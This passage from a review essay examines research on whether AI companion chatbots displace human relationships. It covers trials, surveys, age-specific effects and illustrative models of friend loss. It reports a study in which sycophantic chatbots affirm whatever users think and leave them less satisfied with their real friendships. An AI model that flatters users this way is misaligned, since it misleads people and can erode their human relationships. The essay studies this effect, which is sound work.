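People grew more attached to the warm chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. They rated it 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. People with warm chatbots felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. These effects were strongest at moderate warmth and weaker when the chatbot was extremely friendly. The lack of harm to people's social lives over the month is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because some people wanted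 more of the chatbot at the end than at the start.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of flattery from chatbots. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with an AI every other day or had no AI task. The chatbots either affirmed whatever the user thought, stayed neutral or challenged the user. People with the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 rather than 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). The researchers found no significant change in how much time they spent with others (d = −0.03).

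This is the best experimental support for the idea that an AI companion can change the standard by which people judge their friends. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. Among those who used the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the two groups. The comparison cannot show whether flattery made people less satisfied or the neutral chatbot made them more so, because the main results do not compare either group with people who had no AI task. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so flattery had more chance to do harm than it would in most chats.

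In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues measured the immediate effects of one conversation. Each participant named a person they would normally ask about a problem, then discussed it with a chatbot. Those given the flattering version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). This resembles the need-based explanation of why married people confide less in friends. The effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners, so chatbots may compete more with friendships than with marriages. However, the researchers asked only what participants expected, and some may still have talked to the person they named.

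### A companion or a fellow student

An AI companion can be better than no company but worse than the human company it replaces. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested this with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, the students texted another first-year student the researchers had picked at random, chatted to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal.

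According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other, and by about 2% both among those who used the chatbot Sam and among those who wrote in a journal. Without the journal group for comparison, the small improvement with Sam might have looked like a benefit of the chatbot. Sam did reduce negative mood more than the journal did, so the students were not simply ignoring it.

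The chatbot also expressed more empathy than the human partners, which makes it harder to argue that a better-written companion would have closed the gap. Students expressed much less empathy towards the chatbot than towards each other. Li told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", and suggested that people feel they matter when they can support someone else. Apps whose characters seem to need looking after might give users some of this feeling, though the researchers did not test such an app.

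A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend or invite someone to a study group. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) reports that the pairs had met briefly in person before texting and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a possible new friend, which may explain why its result differs from that of the 15-minute experiment, where neither conversation was likely to lead to further contact.

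The participants also had unusually good opportunities to meet people, and most were not very lonely at the start. Dunn noted that a companion might be more useful to isolated people, such as some older adults. The trial gives no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, but it suggests that students who spend their first weeks at university talking to one could miss the greater benefit of talking to other people.

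### Why relief may not add up

A companion can make people feel better every day without making them less lonely over a month. These results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment, while Guingrich and Graziano asked how often they felt, for example, that they had nobody to talk to. A pleasant chat can make someone feel better at that moment even if they still have few people to talk to.

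Relief also has to last if it is to build up. Let *r* be the drop in loneliness after each daily chat, and *k* the share of it that remains a day later. After many days, the relief left just before the next chat is

*r* × *k* / (1 − *k*)

In the week-long experiment, the relief from each chat, *r*, was 5.9 points. If half of that relief lasted until the next day, users would eventually start each chat 5.9 points less lonely than before they had the app. If only a tenth lasted, they would start 0.7 points less lonely, which is about 0.02 standard deviations and far too little for any of these trials to detect.

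The most convincing evidence for this explanation comes from trials that measured both short-term mood and lasting social benefit in the same people, so differences between samples or products cannot explain why the two outcomes differ. Warm chatbots in the British trial and Sam in the student trial both improved mood after a conversation, but neither produced a lasting social benefit.

Results from a single session are therefore poor evidence about what a companion does to someone's social life.

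### Taking AI away

The trials described so far all gave people a chatbot. In the spring and summer of 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants. A randomly chosen half had to abstain for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites that offered AI assistants, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

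Loneliness fell more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks (β = −0.10), and in-person interactions rose more (β = 0.18). Both effects are small. For loneliness, the p-value of 0.028 implies a confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The abstaining group also reported more social interactions in daily reports, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Time spent socialising rose too, but the average difference was not statistically significant.

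The result is surprising because these people rarely used AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Some said afterwards that they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. About 8% of those who abstained for two weeks described turning to people in this way, and 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Around 42% said their social interactions had improved, and just as many noticed little or no change.

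The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can displace human contact, but much weaker evidence about AI companions. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT for recipes has a reason to call their mother for one, while someone who gives up a companion they confide in might turn to a friend or might just miss the companion. The sample probably included few people who confided in a companion, because everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and a person deeply attached to a chatbot would probably refuse that offer.

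Participants also knew which group they were in. People who give up a technology for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, which could lead them to make an effort to see friends or to remember the fortnight as more sociable than it was. Zhao and colleagues made the comparison group abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem, but one day hardly creates the same expectations as fourteen. The two-week group also received $80 if they complied, while the others received $5.71. The extra $74 could pay for several lunches with friends or improve people's mood when they answered the final survey, although the researchers found no effect on emotional state.

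More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), so the groups may no longer have been comparable by the end. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results. Of those who finished in the two-week group, 81% followed the rules fully. Zhao and colleagues kept the rest in the analysis, so the effect of giving up AI completely may be somewhat larger than they estimated.

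Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was −0.16, larger than during the trial. This could mean people kept up contacts they had renewed. They also said they were using AI less, although the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. However, only 442 of the 625 answered this survey, and an effect that grows after its cause is removed is a reason for caution. Repeating the trial with users of companion apps would be more informative about displacement than following this group for longer.

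### What none of these trials measured

None of the trials reported whether the size of people's networks changed, though two used versions of the Lubben scale, which measures how many relatives and friends someone hears from, can confide in and can call on for help. Kirk and colleagues merged the answers into their score for social health. Zhao and colleagues used theirs as a measure of social support, which rose slightly among people who gave up AI (β = 0.10). People rarely make close friends within two weeks, so the increase probably reflects more contact with people they already knew, or a better opinion of them.

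New friendships are also missing, apart from the students who exchanged contact details. Short trials would struggle to detect a change in them even if researchers asked. Suppose that people make one new friend a year on average. A group of 1,000 would make about

1,000 × 4/52 ≈ 77

new friends in four weeks. If a companion cut that number by a tenth, the group would make 69, but chance alone typically moves such a total by about nine. The companion's effect would be invisible, although over many years it could leave people with noticeably fewer friends.

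The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, whereas couples in the German study took about two years to begin regaining contacts outside the family. Most participants who received a chatbot used it for 5 to 15 minutes a day, far below Character.AI's reported average of 80. Many would never have chosen a companion, and 72% of the people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a companion app. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of how a few minutes a day affects people like these, but not of how a companion affects someone who downloads it at 19, grows fond of it and uses it for ten years.

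## How effects could differ by age and build up over a lifetime

A 15-year-old, a 28-year-old and an 80-year-old could each lose something different by spending an hour a day with an AI companion. The teenager is still learning how friendship works, the 28-year-old may be looking for a partner, and the 80-year-old may have recently been widowed. Several large surveys have covered teenagers, but the evidence on young adults is mostly opinion polls, and there is very little on widowed people.

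### Adolescence

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them (33%) had used AI as a companion, and around 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without such a friendship used a companion, they would make up only 7 of the 33 percentage points. At least

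(33 − 7) / 33 ≈ 79%

of the companion users therefore had a strong friendship in person. Most young users have a friend they could neglect, and few can be using AI because they have no friends at all.

The share of young people with an AI companion depends on what surveys ask, as it does for adults. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar figure from Young Life, a Christian youth organisation that surveyed 11 countries. But Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt found much less emotional use among Danish high-school students. According to the blog Mr Branding (2025), 14.6% of the students had had friend-like conversations with a chatbot and only 2.4% had had social or emotional ones, so some teenagers evidently chat with a bot in a friendly way without confiding in it.

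The Danish students who had emotional conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported by their peers. People in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. Neither study can show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, as Herbener notes in PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* and Gallup's researchers say about their own results.

Younger children show a similar pattern. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Most lonely children were still not daily users. Daily users made up 24% of all the children and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, about 29% of the lonely ones. The survey also counted every kind of AI, including search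 summaries and homework help. Older children used AI more, so if they are also lonelier, age could explain part of the difference.

Most worries about teenagers concern what they might fail to learn. In a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, the psychologist Thao Ha and four colleagues, two of them high-school students, argue that AI could displace the conversations in which teenagers learn to handle conflict and set boundaries. Their examples, reported in Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), include asking a chatbot for validation after an argument with a boyfriend or girlfriend, and asking it for homework help instead of a classmate. Ha and her colleagues also fear that teenagers will come to expect instant replies and constant approval from people. Scientific American adds that a companion cannot teach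 teenagers to cope with being dropped for a new best friend, because it will never drop them.

The homework example is the more plausible of the two, because Zhao and colleagues found something similar in adults, who turned to relatives and colleagues when they had to stop using ChatGPT. The claim about lasting damage to social skills is still conjecture. Testing it would require measuring teenagers' skills before they used a companion and again years later, when they had flatmates and spouses. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of their digital interactions, which is long enough to show how a first relationship develops but too short to show what happens to friendships in adulthood.

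There are also reasons to doubt that AI is already crowding out teenagers' friends. *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support*, in The Express Tribune, reports an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries. In it, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% with friends and 61% with parents. Teenagers could also give up other screen time before time with friends, since a typical American teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Similar fears about social media have not always proved right. Hales followed 653 teenagers for three years in *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* and found no link between early social media use and less time with friends. Unlike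 a chatbot, though, social media connects teenagers with other people and lets them make plans with friends.

### Young adulthood and finding a partner

One in four adults aged 18 to 29 would rather talk to AI than to a real person, according to a survey of 2,000 people in The Independent's *‘I would rush home to speak to ChatGPT’* (2026). In the same survey, more than two thirds said they would cancel plans to spend time online, so some of them may just like staying in. "A real person" could also mean a stranger or someone in a call centre. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked companion users of all ages about friends and family instead, only 11% preferred AI.

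Opinions about what companions could do are even weaker evidence of how people live, because someone can hold them without ever having opened a companion app. The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions* reports that, in a YouGov survey, 32% of people aged 18 to 24 and 38% of those aged 25 to 34 thought companions could deepen personal connections and improve well-being. Half of Indonesians agreed, compared with 20% of Americans.

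Figures on behaviour are more useful, though most count people who have tried something at least once. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. One in five Americans have interacted with AI designed to simulate a romantic partner, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). But in the Elon University poll, only about 2% of adult internet users had used AI for romantic chat in the previous six months. The polls covered different groups, but the gap suggests that few of the many people who try an AI romance keep it up.

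None of these figures measures whether users go on fewer dates or marry later. Folk and Dunn asked people in their year-long panel about new relationships, but their published result is about whether a new relationship changed chatbot use, not whether chatbot use made a new relationship less likely. A test of the second question would need to account for shyness, because shy young adults find partners later than others anyway and may like chatbots more.

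Suppose, though, that companions do make single people a little less keen to date. Whether this delays relationships or prevents them depends on the numbers. In an invented example, a single person has a 25% chance of starting a lasting relationship each year, and a companion cuts it to 20%. The average wait rises from 1/0.25 = 4 years to 1/0.20 = 5 years. The share still single after ten years rises from

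0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%

to

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Most users in this example would still find a partner, about a year later on average. The delay would have a mixed effect on their social networks, because they would meet their in-laws later but also put off the early months of a relationship, when couples tend to see less of their friends. A delay matters more for parenthood. Someone who meets a partner at 39 instead of 36 may have fewer children, or none, and so may never meet the neighbours and other parents people get to know through their children.

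In the example, the chance of meeting someone is the same every year. In reality, it may fall as friends pair off and stop introducing each other to single people, which would make a delay more likely to become permanent.

Such an effect would not show up in marriage statistics for a long time. If one single person in twenty used a companion heavily enough for it to matter, the average yearly chance for all single people would fall only from 25% to 24.75%. Americans were already marrying less than in previous decades (Fortune, 2026), and a change that small would be hard to distinguish from that decline.

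Companions could also affect the years after people settle down. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* finds that companion use is highest among people aged 18 to 49, which includes the years when most people raise children. New parents often get to know their neighbours by asking about sleep, rashes and nurseries. A chatbot can help by answering such questions at three in the morning. This could also remove a reason to talk to the family next door, though that is still conjecture.

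### Old age and widowhood

Only 1% of people aged 65 and over in the Pew survey use AI for company. If a fifth of the respondents in a survey of 5,000 people are in that age group, about ten of them will be companion users, and perhaps three or four of those will be widowed. We can therefore learn almost nothing from general surveys about how companions affect bereaved people.

Older people as a group also seem to need AI companions less than the stereotype suggests. In a survey by Gallup and the technology company Meta, only 17% of people aged 65 and over felt very or fairly lonely, the lowest share of any age group, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Gallup survey finds global ‘loneliness epidemic’*. But that age group includes many contented couples, and a recently widowed man may be far lonelier.

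An AI companion could take over some of the conversation a widower used to have with his wife, such as what was in the news or how he slept. It could also replace some of his calls to friends. People tend to contact their friends more after a spouse dies, and that increase might be smaller if a chatbot meets part of their need for conversation. But he may talk to it mainly at breakfast and late at night, when his friends would not want a call anyway. Researchers could compare how much contact with friends rises among widowed people who do and do not use a companion.

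Published work on older people is mostly about what the technology could do. *Redefining Elderly Care with Agentic AI*, a 2025 overview, presents conversation with AI as a response to the loss of partners and friends. It also describes software that chooses music and photographs from someone's past for reminiscence therapy, and workshops in which a virtual assistant leads a group of older people. The workshops are the most relevant to social networks because participants might make friends with each other, which can't happen in a private conversation about old photographs unless someone else, such as a grandchild, joins in.

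Trials in this field tend to be small and short. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) cites, for example, a two-week feasibility study with people who had mild cognitive impairment and a two-week proof of concept for people with cognitive decline. Such studies can show whether people manage to use a system and tolerate it at home, but they are too short to show whether the user's friends and children stay in touch.

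The most relevant finding is the link between companion use and lower loneliness in the Guangzhou survey. Selection may bias results for older people in the opposite direction from results for teenagers. An 80-year-old who chats to an AI probably has reasonable eyesight, a smartphone and perhaps a grandson who set it up. Each of these could make someone less lonely, so the app could look helpful even if it had no effect.

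The effect on older people may depend heavily on how their relatives respond. Tan (2025), in *A fake friend*, accepts that companions may offer some relief but warns that families should not use them as a reason to step back from elderly relatives. A daughter who knows that her father talks to a companion every evening might ring twice a week instead of four times, and he would have less human company even if he never turned down a call. Trials would need to count the family's calls and visits to detect this.

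Socioemotional selectivity theory doesn't clearly predict whether older people will take to AI companions. Older people tend to prefer company that is rewarding now, which a friendly chatbot offers from the first day, but they also prefer people they already know, and a new chatbot shares no history with them. Low use among older people today may have more to do with unfamiliar technology than with age. Someone who has confided in an AI since the age of 15 may well want to continue at 80, and we can't learn how that would turn out from today's widows, who didn't grow up with AI.

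### Do isolated people bear the risk?

Age may matter less than how much company someone already has. *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that companions add to the social advantages of people who already have strong relationships. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises the reasoning. People with strong families and friendships use a companion as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. Isolated people use it as a substitute, get less practice with other people, and gradually lose the skills they would need to make friends. The *Nature Human Behaviour* paper organises existing evidence into a framework and does not report a new experiment.

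Research on internet use offers a precedent. In 1998, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. In 2002, the team reported that most of the harm had disappeared when it studied the same households again. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support.

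Companions could widen the gap even if an hour with one affected everybody equally. Suppose that a well-connected woman spends 20 hours a week with people and two with a companion, while an isolated man spends four hours with people and ten with a companion. If a tenth of the companion's time comes from human company, the losses are

0.1 × 2 = 0.2 hours, or 1% of her time with people

0.1 × 10 = 1 hour, or 25% of his

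The argument's weak point is its assumption that both would otherwise have spent the same share of those hours with people. The man has few people to see, so most of his ten hours may replace television. If he would have spent only 2% of them with people, he also loses 0.2 hours, which is 5% of his total. The inequality argument depends heavily on how isolated people would otherwise spend their evenings, and few researchers have asked them.

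Studies of chatbots and the internet disagree about who does better.

| Evidence | People with more company or support | People with less |
|---|---|---|
| Kraut's 2002 study of internet use | Better outcomes | Worse outcomes |
| Hu's surveys of Chinese students | Less lonely after feeling supported by a chatbot | No clear benefit |
| Character.AI survey, heavier use | Well-being 0.14 points higher | Well-being 0.36 points higher |
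| Guangzhou survey of older adults | Weaker link with lower loneliness | Stronger link with lower loneliness |

The first two results fit the argument, but the last two contradict it. The last two are weaker evidence on timing because each survey questioned people only once, but Kraut's study covered a period when people mostly met other humans online. In the Character.AI survey, seeking companionship specifically was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree regardless of the size of a person's network.

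Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and also concluded that companions could help some people and harm others. This supports looking at different users separately, but it doesn't show that the number of friends a user has determines whether a companion helps or harms them.

The framework also separates rehearsal from replacement too neatly. In the Common Sense Media survey, children who had a harder time making friends were more likely than others to use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems (48% against 31%), but also to practise conversations or social skills (47% against 37%). If isolated people only used AI as a replacement and connected people used it to rehearse, the children who made friends more easily should have been more likely to practise. It is unknown whether practising helps children who struggle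 to make friends.

Counting friends may also be the wrong way to find the people at risk. In research reported by KEYT, dependent AI use among young people was predicted by feeling like a burden to others, feeling unable to be oneself or having no one to turn to. Their number of friends, the size of their social circle and even their loneliness barely predicted it. A popular student who hates asking for help could therefore be more at risk than a solitary one who doesn't mind asking. Julia Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study, argues that people build reciprocity by burdening one another. On this view, when someone uses a chatbot to spare a friend the trouble of listening, the friend loses a reason to ask for help next time.

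Isolated users can also have the most to gain. De Freitas describes research on students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. He suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. According to SmarterArticles, 30 of the 1,006 students volunteered that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell from these accounts how many would have recovered anyway. Still, for someone whose suicidal thoughts stopped because of Replika, having somewhat fewer friends five years later would be a minor drawback.

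The evidence that isolated people rely more on companions is stronger than the evidence that companions harm them more. Stanford University (2026) warns that people with limited networks could fall into a vicious circle of heavy use and shrinking contact. This would require companion use to reduce contact among people who already have little, which none of these studies measured over time.

### How small effects accumulate

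As with a romantic partner, a small drop in the number of new friends could add up over decades. Suppose that someone makes *f* friends a year and loses touch with a share *d* of the friends they have. Their total stops changing when gains equal losses:

*f* = *d* × number of friends

number of friends = *f*/*d*

Someone who makes 1.5 friends a year and loses 10% of them settles at 1.5/0.10 = 15. If a companion then cuts new friendships by a fifth, to 1.2 a year, the total eventually settles at 12. It gets there slowly. After *t* years, the number is

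12 + 3 × 0.9ᵗ

which gives 14.7 after one year and about 13.8 after five. It takes between six and seven years to reach even half of the final loss. All these numbers are illustrative, including the cut of a fifth, because nobody has measured how companions affect the rate at which people make friends.

The long-term result also depends on how the person and their friends respond. In the table, everyone starts with 15 friends and new friendships fall by a fifth, under different assumptions.

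| Illustrative case | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cut is permanent and nothing else changes | 14.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 12 |
| The person gives up the companion after two years | 14.7 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15 |
| The person makes an extra effort as friends drop away | 14.7 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Half of new friends come through existing friends | 14.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 10 |

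In the third case, a person with fewer than 15 friends makes extra friends each year, at a rate of one for every ten they are short. In the fourth, having fewer friends means fewer introductions, so the initial loss leads to further losses. All four cases look the same after one year, so even with a perfect measurement then, researchers could not tell a passing dip from the loss of a third of someone's friends.

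Real measurements are far from perfect. In the Swiss survey of people over 55, the number of close friends had a standard deviation of about 4, so a loss of 0.3 friends is

0.3 / 4 = 0.075 standard deviations

A trial would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss of friends after a year, but only about 170 per group after five years. A four-week trial would need nearly half a million per group, because the loss by then would be about a fortieth of a friend. Counting everyone's friends at the start would reduce these numbers, but the four-week trial would still be too large to be practical.

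Several things could offset the loss. Many people lose interest in a companion within weeks, so the second case may be the most common. Practice with a chatbot might help people make more new friends rather than fewer. Marriage, children and new jobs also bring new people into a network with little effort. People may adapt to a technology after a bad start, as the households in Kraut's research did, although the internet was filling up with people they knew at the same time.

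A companion could instead cause more old friendships to lapse without changing the number of new ones. If the yearly loss rose from 10% to 12%, the total would again be 14.7 after one year, but would settle at 1.5/0.12 = 12.5. Researchers would have to record friends' names, not just totals, to tell this apart from a shortage of new friends.

Such a loss would look different at different ages. A 19-year-old with five friends is still building her network. If she made 1.5 new friends a year, she would have about 9.1 friends at 24. If an AI companion cut that rate to 1.2, she would have 7.9. She would truthfully report having more friends than when she downloaded the app, and researchers without a comparison group would record a success. An 80-year-old who makes one new friend every two years would lose much less from the same cut of a fifth, about two thirds of a friend over ten years. He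 would be affected more by what happens to the friends and relatives he already has.
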